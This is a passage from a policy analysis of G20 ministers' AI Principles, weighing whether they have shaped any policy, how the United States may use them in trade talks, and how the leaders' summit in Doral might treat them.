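By early December there was no sign that any law, regulator or trade negotiator had cited the Principles. Three months is too short for most governments to draft a bill, let alone pass one.

Some policies have moved in the direction the ministers favoured, but for other reasons. The EU's effort to loosen its AI rules, for instance, began before Chapel Hill. Evidence that the Principles changed a policy would be a government quoting them, or dropping a plan it had previously defended.

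Trade talks are a likely place for that to happen. The scholar in the Global Times expects Washington to build on the text in later AI agreements, exports and talks on technical standards. The commentary cites as evidence a 2025 executive order that promotes the worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and governance models. The forecast is reasonable because the United States already uses tariffs to press the EU over its digital rules, and a text the EU endorsed would help it do so. But the EU could reply by quoting the text's sentence on national sovereignty.

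### The route to the leaders' summit

The G20's leaders meet in Doral on 14 and 15 December. As of 5 December, no government is known to have confirmed that formal adoption of the Principles is on the agenda. Early press coverage described the ministers' endorsement as preparation for adoption at that meeting, but the ministers did not promise this, and neither the Principles nor the Ministerial Statement refers to the leaders.

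The few leaks about the leaders' declaration do not settle the matter. In late June, two delegation members told Patrick that the United States wanted to narrow the text to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", a list that does not include AI. However, both spoke anonymously and were annoyed by the negotiation, and they spoke before the ministers endorsed the Principles.

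Precedent suggests that the leaders will at least mention the Principles in their declaration. In 2019 they welcomed the G20 AI Principles in Osaka less than three weeks after their ministers had agreed on them. The United States, as host, also wants to show results. Because 20 members have already accepted the text, it is easier to include than a new paragraph on trade. But the leaders may not agree on the rest of the declaration. The foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in October, and if the leaders fail too, the Principles could appear only in a statement by the American chair.

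The leaders could "adopt" or "endorse" the Principles, "welcome" them, or merely "note" the ministers' work. None of these wordings would make the Principles binding. But any clear commitment to them in the leaders' declaration would be among those the G20 Research Group could select for its compliance assessments, and members would then have a year to show what they had done.
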